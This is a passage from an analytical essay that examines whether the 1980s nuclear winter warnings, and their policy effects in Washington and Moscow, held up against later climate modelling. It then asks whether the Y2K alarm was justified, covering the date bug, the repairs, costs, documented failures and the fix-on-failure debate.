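Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, his essay for *Foreign Affairs*, dealt with policy openly. He argued in five steps:

1. Somewhere around 500 to 2,000 nuclear explosions would be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe.
2. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, those meant for targets in each other's homeland.
3. Nobody could be sure that every future leader, officer and computer would prevent a large war.
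4. If the world's arsenals were below the threshold, no accident or act of madness could cause the catastrophe.
5. An arsenal that small could still destroy a country, so deterrence would survive.

He concluded that the world should cut its strategic weapons by more than 90 percent. He calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years at its current population, some 500 trillion people would live, so extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

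The first step is the weakest. Elsewhere in the essay Sagan gave two thresholds, a few hundred explosions over cities or 2,000 to 3,000 large ones on the ground at places such as missile silos. The danger depended on how much smoke and dust went up, and a count of warheads is only a rough guide to that. Martin reports that later researchers rejected or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. Without one, fewer weapons would still mean less danger, but the world would not become safe at any particular number.

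The 90 percent cut Sagan proposed was also too small by his own reasoning. It would have left 1,800 warheads, near the top of the range where he placed the threshold for nuclear winter. He wrote that prudent policy would assume a threshold below the bottom of that range, and getting under 500 warheads would have required a cut of more than 97 percent.

Step five is open to Brent Scowcroft's objection on *Viewpoint* that very small arsenals might be less stable. If deep cuts made war more likely, more people could die, even if the cuts removed the risk of a climatic catastrophe. Sagan put so much weight on future generations that he would presumably have accepted a somewhat higher risk of a smaller war. But with that much weight, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else, and neither he nor Ehrlich had estimated the chance.

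Other people accepted the science and drew different conclusions. One was that governments could agree not to aim at cities, though Sagan replied that nobody could verify such a promise. Another was that they could build small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground and start few fires. Sagan expected people to propose these and called them "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon", because a country could use them without bringing nuclear winter on itself. Reason argued that the danger strengthened the case for civil defence, newer weapons and SDI. The Australian government argued that since nuclear winter would affect everyone, Australia would gain nothing by closing the American bases on its soil.

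### Congress and research money

Congress took an interest in the subject before Sagan made it famous. It held hearings in September 1982 in response to Crutzen and Birks, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study by Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024). Congress was much more active after the campaign. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic representative from Colorado, brought Sagan and Teller together before members of Congress in the spring of 1984, and committees held hearings that July and September and again in 1985.

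Congress also passed a law requiring the secretary of defense to report by 1 March 1985 on the science of nuclear winter and its implications for nuclear strategy, arms control and civil defence. Another required the administration to hold talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies. These are policy effects in the strict sense, since Congress would be very unlikely to have written either provision without the idea of nuclear winter. But they only required officials to study and report, and did not require them to change any weapon or plan.

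The Pentagon budgeted $400,000 for nuclear winter research in fiscal year 1983, $1.1 million in 1984 and $1.5 million in 1985, and planned $2.5 million for 1986. The Energy Department was spending roughly another $2 million a year by 1985. Fiscal year 1983 ended a month before the *Parade* article, so that year's funding cannot have been a response to it. The publicity probably accounts for some of the later growth, though the new scientific questions would have attracted funding anyway.

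### The Pentagon's report

The Department of Defense's *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), the report Congress had ordered, accepted that a nuclear war might seriously cool the northern hemisphere but stressed that nobody could predict by how much. It quoted advisers who thought that months of freezing and no long-term effect at all were both still possible. This was a fair account of the science at the time. A National Academy of Sciences committee had also found large uncertainties, along with "a clear possibility" of severe effects.

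The department concluded that the finding "only strengthen[ed]" the need to prevent nuclear war, and that deterrence, arms control and SDI remained sound ways to do so. It argued that even a single layer of missile defence might reduce the climatic danger more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. It rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter would deter Soviet leaders, because nobody knew whether they believed in it. Emergency planners saw no reason to change civil defence policy until the science was clearer.

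The argument for SDI depended on a system that did not exist. Sagan had cited optimistic estimates that 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles would get through. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads, even 5 percent would be 500, the bottom of his range. The department had a stronger case when it said that newer weapons were smaller and that it did not target civilians as such. But many military and industrial targets were in or near cities, and attacks on them would start fires there whatever the intention.

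The preface gives the best reason to doubt that the department had really reconsidered its strategy. According to the preface, each time there had been an alarm about the global effects of nuclear war, officials had concluded that the basic policy would be right even if the effect were very severe. By that reasoning, no scientific finding could have changed the policy. *Nature* headlined its story "Pentagon says yes, it may happen, but 'so what?'"

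Congress asked for another version the following year. In March 1986 Congress's auditors published their own review, GAO's *Nuclear Winter* (1986), which also emphasised the uncertainties. The Los Angeles Times had meanwhile obtained a 73-page study that a consulting firm had written for the Defense Nuclear Agency, and reported on it in *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The consultants warned that moving people from cities to the countryside, as existing plans required, might not improve their long-term chances of survival. The Defense Department had not released the study and said it did not represent official policy.

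Reagan took nuclear winter more seriously than some of his officials did. The National Security Archive notes that he called it "theoretically possible". In an interview with *The New York Times* in February 1985, he recalled that a volcano had once caused a year without a summer, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do. But according to Scouras and colleagues, he also used nuclear winter to justify SDI, much as he had used *The Day After*.

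### The Soviet reception

Soviet scientists joined the campaign early. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional climate model in Moscow in 1983, and Sagan thanked Soviet colleagues for independent confirmation. The Pentagon replied that the Soviet scientists had put other people's worst-case smoke estimates into an obsolete American model. If so, the Soviet result was a much weaker check on TTAPS than Sagan suggested.

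The official Soviet position was that scientists had proved nuclear winter and that the United States should therefore accept Soviet arms control proposals. Leon Gouré, an American specialist on Soviet civil defence, told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign that nuclear winter had affected Soviet strategy. The authorities were less receptive when their own citizens raised the subject. Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace group in Moscow, sought to publicise nuclear winter as a threat to both sides, and was tried for "aggravated hooliganism".

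The case that nuclear winter had real influence on policy rests largely on Mikhail Gorbachev. His advisers included Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, two physicists who had worked with American scientists on arms control. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), the American physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that he and his colleagues had hoped the Soviet scientists they met were influential, but learned of their connection to Gorbachev only after he took over. The advisers could have told Gorbachev about nuclear winter directly, and Martin thought in 1988 that scientists close to Gorbachev had used it to shape Soviet disarmament proposals.

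Gorbachev later told Salon (2000) that Russian and American models had predicted a nuclear winter, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us". According to Smithsonian magazine, he told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. These statements are better evidence of influence than anything comparable for *The Day After*, because they come from the man who made the decisions. But Gorbachev made the Salon remark more than twelve years after the INF Treaty, when he was leading an environmental organisation, and in answer to a question that linked disarmament with the environment. His remark to Reagan may have been partly a courtesy.

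Gorbachev also had other reasons for seeking disarmament. He told Der Spiegel in 2015 that relations with the West would have been a dead end without it, and that the economic burden of the arms race "did indeed play a role". In an interview quoted in Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, recalled scientists' warnings of a "nuclear disaster". Those warnings could have been about nuclear winter, but Soviet leaders knew even without climate models that nuclear war would be a disaster. Nuclear winter probably gave Gorbachev one more argument for a policy he would have pursued anyway.

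### Did it change anything that mattered?

Rubinson (2014) argues in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* that historians have been too quick to dismiss the campaign. He finds that it influenced the American debate despite the quarrels over the science, and that it gave Soviet dissidents a way to challenge official secrecy. In a review of the article, Knoblauch (2014) accepts its conclusion that Congress largely ignored nuclear winter while some Soviet leaders listened. "Largely ignored" is a little unfair, since Congress held several hearings and ordered reports, but it is accurate for weapons and strategy.

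The historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest account of the episode, concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but did little to shape policy. Scouras and colleagues likewise found no definitive evidence that it contributed much to the arms reductions of the late 1980s. Rubinson disagrees with them less than it seems, because he writes mostly about the debate over nuclear winter, while they write mostly about its effect on policy.

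American war planning is the strongest evidence against the claim that nuclear winter had a large effect. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the political scientist Lynn Eden showed that US planners had for decades calculated damage from blast but not from fire. Nuclear winter depended on fire, so it gave them a strong reason to revise their methods, yet they went on predicting damage mainly from blast.

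The arsenals eventually shrank, but not to Sagan's threshold. His *Foreign Affairs* essay included a schedule for deep cuts that would have brought the world below it by 2000. He dismissed another plan, which would have taken until about 2020, as too slow. In 2020 the United States and Russia still had about 3,000 strategic warheads deployed between them, and thousands more in storage.

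## Was the nuclear winter forecast right?

The TTAPS scientists were right that enough soot high in the atmosphere would cool the ground, and later climate models have consistently shown the same effect. They were less accurate about its size. Models from the later 1980s showed roughly half the cooling that TTAPS had predicted for the first weeks, though in more recent models the cooling lasts for years. Nobody knows how likely a nuclear winter is, because nobody can say with much confidence how much soot burning cities would send up, or estimate the chance of a war that would burn them.

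### From burning cities to lost harvests

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away. The blast that follows blows out some of these fires and starts others by breaking buildings open. If enough fuel burns at once, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives up a tall column of smoke. The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 covered 12 square kilometres. One modern strategic weapon could ignite several hundred, according to SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, an international scientific review from the 1980s.

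*Nuclear Winter: A Matter of Degrees* (Levi and Rothman, 1985) shows how TTAPS calculated the amount of smoke from the fires. For the outer parts of cities, TTAPS assumed fires covering 228,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of the United Kingdom. These would burn 15 kilograms of material per square metre, or 3.4 billion tonnes in all. About 4.5 percent of that would become fine smoke, and rain would wash out a quarter of the smoke almost at once, leaving 115 million tonnes. Fires in city centres added 14 million tonnes and forest fires 81 million, for a total of 210 million.

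Spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, that comes to about 0.8 grams above each square metre of ground. If each gram absorbs as much light as an opaque sheet of 2 square metres, the smoke has an "optical depth" of 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. Every thin layer of smoke absorbs the same fraction of whatever light reaches it, so the light shrinks exponentially as the smoke increases:

share of light getting through = e^(−optical depth) = e^(−1.6) ≈ 20 percent

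Half as much smoke would let through 45 percent of the sunlight, and twice as much would let through 4 percent. These figures assume that the sun is directly overhead. When it is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light crosses twice as much smoke, so the original amount would also let through only 4 percent.

Levi and Rothman thought the total could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 318 million tonnes. By the same arithmetic, 4 million tonnes would let through about 97 percent of the light from an overhead sun, a haze that few people would notice, while 318 million tonnes would let through about 8 percent, leaving a deep gloom.

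Soot cools the ground because it absorbs sunlight but lets most of the ground's heat escape to space as infrared radiation. The amount of cooling depends heavily on the soot's height. Levi and Rothman illustrate this with a deliberately crude model in which the surface starts at 30°C. A completely black layer of smoke above the gases that trap the earth's heat lowers the surface to −39°C. The same layer below those gases lowers it only to 9°C, because the gases send much of the heat back down.

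Height also affects how long the smoke lasts. Rain normally clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. It does not rain in the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 kilometres over much of the northern hemisphere, so fine particles can stay there for years. Sunlight might lift some smoke that high by heating it and making the air around it rise. In one model of a July war, this effect left ten times as much smoke in the air after three weeks.

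Crops can fail with much less cooling than it takes to freeze the ground. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled the northern hemisphere by about 1°C or less, but snow fell in New England in June 1816. Sagan cited an estimate that a drop of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize production in the United States, even if farms and transport were undamaged.

### What TTAPS calculated

The group simulated several dozen nuclear wars. In the baseline case, 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons cooled the land by up to about 35°C within a few weeks, and temperatures were still below normal a year later. Average daylight fell to a few percent of normal. This is darker than the 20 percent in the example above, mainly because the sun is rarely overhead and because dust and smoke also scatter light. A war that raised dust but no smoke cooled the land by at most 7°C, so smoke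 caused the severe cold. Dust, which explosions throw higher, made the cold last longer.

The 100-megaton attack on cities, which Sagan used to argue that the threshold for nuclear winter was very low, was forecast to cause about as much cooling as the baseline case. Levi and Rothman found that this was partly because the group had changed its assumptions. It doubled the fuel in city centres, doubled the share of each city that counted as centre, and more than doubled the smoke from each tonne burned. Together these changes gave nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline assumptions would have. The attack would also have had to burn the centres of about 1,000 cities with a combined population of more than 500 million.

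The model was one-dimensional. It followed heat and light up and down a single column of air, which represented a whole planet of dry land with no seasons or winds. In the model, smoke covered the hemisphere instantly and evenly. Leaving out the oceans mattered most, because water holds a lot of heat and warms the air that blows over it. The group estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent near coasts. A 35°C drop would then become a drop of about 25°C in Kansas and 10°C in Portugal.

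Sagan told readers of *Foreign Affairs* about the 30 percent correction, then left it out of his discussion "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out effects that might have kept the smoke in the air longer. A margin of safety is sensible when designing a bridge, but it makes a forecast bleaker than the calculations behind it.

*LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues, August 1983), an internal report from the Livermore weapons laboratory, reached similar conclusions. The National Security Archive featured it in an October 2024 update to its online briefing book on nuclear winter. The Livermore team assumed a 5,300-megaton war and 208 million tonnes of smoke. In its two-dimensional model, which allowed for smoke spreading north and south, northern land cooled by an average of 5 to 10°C within about two weeks.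 The team thought the cooling could reach 30°C in places.

This is good evidence that the idea was more than a campaigners' invention, since a weapons laboratory had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But the check was only partly independent, because the team assumed a similar war, started from TTAPS's smoke estimates before adjusting them, and cited TTAPS's calculations for a 30-degree drop. The team was also franker about what it did not know, writing that the amount of smoke might be uncertain by more than a factor of ten. It considered smoke from firestorms unlikely to reach the stratosphere.

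### The milder forecasts of 1984 to 1990

Three-dimensional models, which include oceans, seasons and winds, at first seemed to support the severe version of the forecast. *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984) found that temperatures in the middle of continents could fall well below freezing within days in any season. But it assumed an optical depth of three, almost twice the figure in the example above, and held the smoke in place for one to three weeks.

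Once modellers let the wind move the smoke and the rain remove it, the results became milder. In a Livermore model that released the smoke at a few separate points, the land directly underneath still cooled by 30 to 35°C in July, but large areas were hardly affected at first. With a tenth as much smoke, only a few places cooled, and by just a few degrees.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two of the three scientists behind the 1984 paper, published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*. They thought the temperatures in their newer simulations were closer to those of autumn than winter, and that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original hypothesis now had a vanishingly low probability. *Nuclear Winter: Implications for civil defense*, a review of the research that followed TTAPS, put the cooling at 15 to 25°C after a summer war and a few degrees after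 a winter one. It suggested that a loss of rainfall might be more serious than the cold.

The TTAPS scientists revised their figures in *Science* in 1990. They now expected average land temperatures under the smoke to fall by 10 to 20°C after a major war, with larger drops in the middle of continents. They correctly maintained that the basic physics still held, but their critics were also right that the original headline temperatures did not hold up.

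The revision mattered more for some of the predicted harms than for others. If summer temperatures fell from 25°C to 10°C instead of to −10°C, people would be much less likely to freeze and would still have liquid water, but most of the year's crops would probably still fail. Thompson and Schneider accepted this and warned that hunger in countries far from the fighting could kill more people than the explosions.

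### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Sagan warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the possible effect to the year without a summer that followed Tambora. Iraqi troops then set more than 600 wells alight, and crews put out the last fire in November. The smoke turned day into night in parts of the Gulf and cooled the ground beneath it by several degrees. But most of it stayed within about 5 kilometres of the ground, and rain soon washed it out. South Asia's harvests did not fail. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

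Sagan's forecast about Kuwait was wrong, but the fires were a poor test of what would happen if cities burned. Scientists who flew through the smoke that spring estimated that the wells produced about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. A full year at that rate would have produced 1.2 million tonnes, less than 1 percent of the smoke that TTAPS predicted within days or weeks. The wells also burned as hundreds of separate jets spread over an oilfield, so their heat lifted the smoke much less than a single fire covering many square kilometres would have.

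The fires did count against one part of the theory. Sagan had expected sunlight to heat the smoke and make it rise, but very little of it rose that way. Rain may wash out smoke that starts near the ground before it can climb far. Smoke is more likely to keep rising if it starts higher. In August 2017, forest fires in British Columbia sent smoke to about 12 kilometres, and sunlight lifted it to 23 kilometres over the next two months. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), a simulation study of how wind, humidity and other weather affect smoke from large fires, acknowledges that satellites and other instruments have observed this kind of lifting. The effect is therefore real, but it depends on the fire first sending the smoke high enough.

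### Later models and the dispute over soot

Starting in 2007, the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues, including Brian Toon of the original TTAPS group, revisited the question with modern climate models. In their simulation of a war between the United States and Russia, 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the planet, oceans included, by an average of 7 to 8°C. Sunlight heated the soot, which rose far into the stratosphere. The planet was still about 4°C colder than normal ten years later, so TTAPS may have underestimated how long the cooling would last.

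The same researchers also studied a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed that it would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that the world would cool by a little over 1°C. The war would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) notes that a 2014 study found a loss of 20 to 25 percent of the world's ozone, while a 2021 study found a loss of about 40 percent for the same amount of soot, after revising the assumptions about particle size and nitrogen oxides.

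In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others fed such results into models of crops and fisheries. In their simulations, 5 million tonnes of soot reduced the calories from the world's crops by about 7 percent over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, the loss reached about 90 percent, and more than 5 billion people could starve. The researchers assumed that international trade in food would stop, which is reasonable after such a war but accounts for many of the deaths. Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves, so even this severe forecast does not support Sagan's warning about extinction.

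All of these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which the climate modellers mostly took as given. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires themselves, again for 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They found that the fires would make about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million tonnes would rise above 12 kilometres. They concluded that the effect on the climate would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Robock, Toon and others replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an American suburb, which has much less to burn than the centre of Karachi or Mumbai, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes.

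A Livermore study in 2020 suggests that both groups could be right about different places. In its simulations, smoke from areas with little fuel stayed low and rain removed it within weeks, while smoke from areas with dense fuel reached the stratosphere and dimmed the sun for about four years. This counts against TTAPS, the 1983 forecast, because more than half of its smoke came from the outer parts of cities, where it assumed that about a seventh as much material would burn per square metre as in the centres. But TTAPS also assumed larger bombs, which would start larger fires and might lift the smoke higher.

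### How likely is a nuclear winter?

Congress asked for a new assessment in its defence legislation for 2021, and the National Academies published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report's committee judged that scientists understand the climate's response to soot fairly well. It found the largest uncertainties in which targets a government would attack, how they would burn, and how ecosystems, farming and trade would respond afterwards. Past city fires may be a poor guide, because building materials and fire safety have changed. Researchers also know little about how rubble burns or how quickly rain would remove the soot.

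These uncertainties multiply. Suppose that the area burned, the fuel per hectare, the smoke from each tonne of fuel and the share of smoke reaching the stratosphere could each be twice or half the best estimate. If all four errors went in the same direction, the estimate of soot in the stratosphere would be 16 times too high or too low. That is unlikely, but two or three such errors would be enough to make the difference between a bad harvest and a catastrophe.

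The National Academies committee offered modellers four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It based them on current arsenals and assumed that governments would use only about half of their weapons. Even the largest scenario has less than a fifth as many explosions as TTAPS's baseline, so the war that Sagan described in 1983 is no longer realistic. But the committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how any of the four wars would affect the climate.

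They also did not estimate how likely such a war is, and neither had Sagan in 1983. The yearly chance of a nuclear winter is the chance of a large nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war would put enough soot into the stratosphere. The first depends on politics, and estimates of it are mostly guesswork. Research could reduce the uncertainty about the second, but little has been done. In the abstract for an October 2026 CISAC lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, Toon wrote that nobody had measured the smoke from burning buildings and that no federal agency had set up a research programme. Toon has argued for four decades that the danger is serious, but someone who thinks it is exaggerated would need the same measurements to prove it.

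## Was the Y2K alarm justified?

The alarm was justified for large organisations whose computers handled payments, benefits or stock, because they found faults in testing that would have stopped important work. It was mostly unjustified for small firms, and for the lifts, cars and power stations in the more frightening stories. Nobody knows how much of the several hundred billion dollars spent on repairs was necessary, mainly because hardly anyone tried to find out afterwards.

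### The fault and the two repairs

Early programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so 1999 became 99 and 2000 would become 00. Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 at 5 percent interest on 1 January 1999. A year later, the bank's program calculates the account's age by subtracting 99 from 00 and gets −99. If the program can't store the minus sign, it treats the account as 99 years old, and with compound interest the balance comes to about $125,000 instead of $1,050.

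Date comparisons went wrong too, because 00 is less than 99. Martyn Thomas, who led international Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, told Columbia Engineering about a British shop that received tinned meat in the late 1980s with a use-by date of 01/00. Its computer rejected the meat as more than 80 years old, and then rejected the replacement. Two-digit years also caused errors that didn't involve the year 2000. According to SRI's *Computer-Related Risks*, a kindergarten in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to enrol in 1992 because the software had kept only the last two digits of her birth year.

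One repair was to store all four digits of the year, so that 2000 minus 1999 gives 1. This was the most reliable method, but because programs pass dates to each other, programmers had to change all connected programs and files together. A bank could easily have more than 50,000 programs.

The other repair, called windowing, left the two digits alone and changed how programs read them. A program might treat 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. The account opened in 99 is then one year old in 00. Windowing was quicker, but a customer born in 1940 would seem to have been born in 2040, and two systems with different cut-off years could read the same date a century apart. Windowing also only postpones the fault, in this example until 2050.

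Most Y2K faults occurred before or after midnight on 1 January 2000. Programs that handled future dates, such as credit card expiry dates, had to process the year 2000 well before it arrived. Many organisations also began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999. Other programs ran only at the end of a month or a year, so their faults would appear later. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that 35 percent of failures would come in 1999, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent during the rest of that year.

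### From "Doomsday 2000" to NBC's disaster film

Peter de Jager, a Canadian, noticed the Y2K fault in the late 1970s as a young computer operator at IBM, and his manager laughed at him, according to Time. In September 1993 he published an article in the trade magazine *Computerworld*, whose editors titled it "Doomsday 2000". In an extract reproduced by RVS, a German computing research group, de Jager compares the situation to a car crash the driver can see coming but can't avoid. His specific forecast was more modest, that the fault would cost billions of dollars in programming. He also complained that his profession was reluctant to deal with it.

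De Jager also used more frightening images. In *You've got to be Kidding!* (1997), he asked readers to imagine every computer program in the world going on strike, with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries to shops. He later said he had only wanted people to test their systems.

The technical warning was that programs would get dates wrong, and anyone could check it by setting a test computer's clock forward. For society to collapse, the faults would also have had to stop electricity and telephones almost everywhere at once, and spread faster than people could work around them. There was much less evidence for any of this. But according to KQED's *20 Years Ago, Waiting for the Collapse of Civilization*, *Wired* reported in August 1998 that some programmers expected the power grid to go dead and shops to empty within days. Gary North, a religious writer who wanted to deny citizenship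 to people who refused baptism, ran a popular website predicting collapse. *LA Weekly* pointed out that many close observers who didn't share his religious views were also very worried.

Much of the fear concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). By that measure, the earlier forecast was at least 2,000 times too high. The chips in most cars and household appliances count hours or miles and do not track the year, according to The New York Review of Books.

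Moderate forecasts made poor television. In November 1998 a guest on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* predicted "a few pretty bad situations" but no catastrophes, and admitted that nobody really knew. He later wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999) that most people would prefer "a mesmerizing revelation to such a bland conclusion". According to On the Media, a video presented by Leonard Nimoy, who played Spock in *Star Trek*, included warnings that lifts and heating might stop working.

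NBC broadcast its disaster film *Y2K* on 21 November 1999, sixteen years and a day after *The Day After*. In the film, the north-eastern United States loses power, a nuclear plant near Seattle comes within seconds of a meltdown, and cell doors open at a Texas prison. NBC added a disclaimer that the film was "not based on fact" (Los Angeles Times, *Technology Experts Take Dim View of the Apocalyptic 'Y2K'*). New York's community bankers feared a run on the banks, and the electricity companies' trade association protested that the grid was ready. Declan McCullagh, a journalist who had seen the film in advance, thought it no more likely to cause panic than a film about an asteroid (*NBC Y2K movie causes panic*, 1999).

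McCullagh was right, as no panic followed. The film can't have had much effect on the repairs, because NBC showed it less than six weeks before the deadline. By then the official forecasts were fairly accurate. According to International Information Programs, John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's preparations, told Congress on 4 November that power, telephones and banking would keep working, although "not every system will be fixed".

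### What governments did and what it cost

The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, began its repairs in 1989, four years before de Jager's article. Most of the government started much later. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the problem and urged President Clinton to put someone in charge of it. Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by Koskinen, in February 1998. Two months later the Senate set up its special committee, which held 35 hearings.

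Companies were afraid to tell each other what they knew, because a customer might sue over a statement that turned out to be wrong. In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith. A second law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits over Y2K failures. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding. Congress would have had no reason to do any of this without the warnings, but the technical evidence would probably have been enough to persuade it, even without the stories of collapse.

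Other governments started later. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen recalled that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". By a second meeting six months later, nearly all of the 170 or so countries attending had begun serious work. Australia's federal government budgeted A$544 million. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999.

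Estimates of the total cost vary widely:

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.3 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| US government and business | About $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
| Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
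| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Australian government |

Organisations had no agreed method for estimating costs. Many counted their lines of code and allowed a dollar for each, which probably overstated the later costs. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, automatic tools eventually cut the price of repairs to a few pennies a line. The totals also include new computers that organisations would have bought anyway a year or two later. Even the Commerce Department's relatively low figure comes to about $360 for every American.

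### What failed

The Senate committee collected hundreds of reported faults but could not verify each one. Most were trivial. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and the tills at a Godiva chocolate shop in New York failed for up to three hours. Some were more serious. A bank's fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, a US intelligence satellite system lost the use of its ground station, and a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heat. A system failure cut a Ukrainian nuclear plant's output by 45 percent.

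The worst documented harm came from a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England. Its software estimated a pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome partly from her age, and it began calculating ages wrongly on 4 January 2000. About 150 women at high risk received low-risk results. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. The staff noticed that the results looked odd but attributed this to a different mix of patients, and nobody found the fault until late May.

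The total number of failures is unknown because companies and governments had little reason to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents there.

### The case for fix on failure

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, was one of the few commentators who argued before 2000 that most of the work was unnecessary. He recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing a system when a fault appears rather than searching for faults in advance. Organisations deal with most software bugs this way. He made an exception for a few critical systems, so he disagreed with the programmers only about the rest, which included the microwave ovens that his own government organisation was told to check.

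Quiggin's main evidence is that places that did little fared about as well as places that did a lot. Many American small businesses and many schools were unprepared, and much of Eastern Europe had done almost nothing. Italy had started late and repaired only critical systems. Shortly before the date change, a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. None of these places had serious trouble.

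The President's Council suggested that small firms had probably had faults and fixed them quickly without telling anyone. In surveys before the date change, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had a Y2K fault, and the public had noticed almost none of these faults. Quiggin replied that this was fix-on-failure, and that it had worked. At the hardware chain Ace Hardware, for example, a screen in the Saipan store, in the western Pacific, showed the year 1900 at midnight, and the company sent a correction to all its stores before midnight reached the United States.

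Quiggin also argued that the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. He reasoned that if about a third of the failures were due in 1999 and none had hit a critical system, the best estimate for 2000 was also none. This is reasonable but less conclusive than he suggests. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been five or six. Many large organisations had also repaired their systems by then, so the lack of critical failures in 1999 is weak evidence of what would have happened without the repairs. At most it was a reason to stop spending, and much of the money had already been spent.

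### The replies to Quiggin

The Conversation argues that other people's work protected the unprepared, because software companies distributed corrections worldwide. This is convincing for common packaged software. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reports that a British consultancy tested 4,000 popular packages and found that 64 percent could go wrong in some way. A small firm in Milan could install the same corrections as one in London. But these corrections didn't fix programs that companies had written for themselves, which were supposed to be the biggest problem. Quiggin also asked why Australia hadn't copied Italy and waited for other countries to do the work. It probably could have, at least for minor systems, though not every country could have waited.

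The poorest countries also had fewer computers and so less to go wrong, but Italy had plenty of computers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center calculated spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each, and its index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The number of computers therefore can't explain most of the difference in spending. The center also attributed the difference to late starters paying much less for the same work and to some countries' costs being easier to see, and these factors probably explain more of it.

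A stronger reply is that countries that seemed unprepared in the autumn of 1999 did a lot of repair work in the last two months. Many simply set their computers' clocks back. The calendar for 2000 matched the one for 1972, so a machine set to 1972 would get the days of the week right but not the year. These countries did do some work, though critics sometimes say they did none. However, they got through with quick, temporary repairs, which supports Quiggin's view that the thorough approach cost too much.

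The best evidence that the repairs were needed comes from testing. Time reported that a 1993 test with the clock set forward crashed the missile-warning system at NORAD. A programmer at a grocery company, commenting on Quiggin's blog post *An echo of Y2K* (2009), recalled that when his team moved the clocks on test systems forward, the company could not issue purchase orders, send invoices or take deliveries. Another commenter wrote that the one part of his organisation that refused to cooperate collapsed on New Year's Day, with serious consequences for several days. Both commenters had worked on the repairs and were writing from memory, but the evidence that such faults existed does not depend on hindsight.

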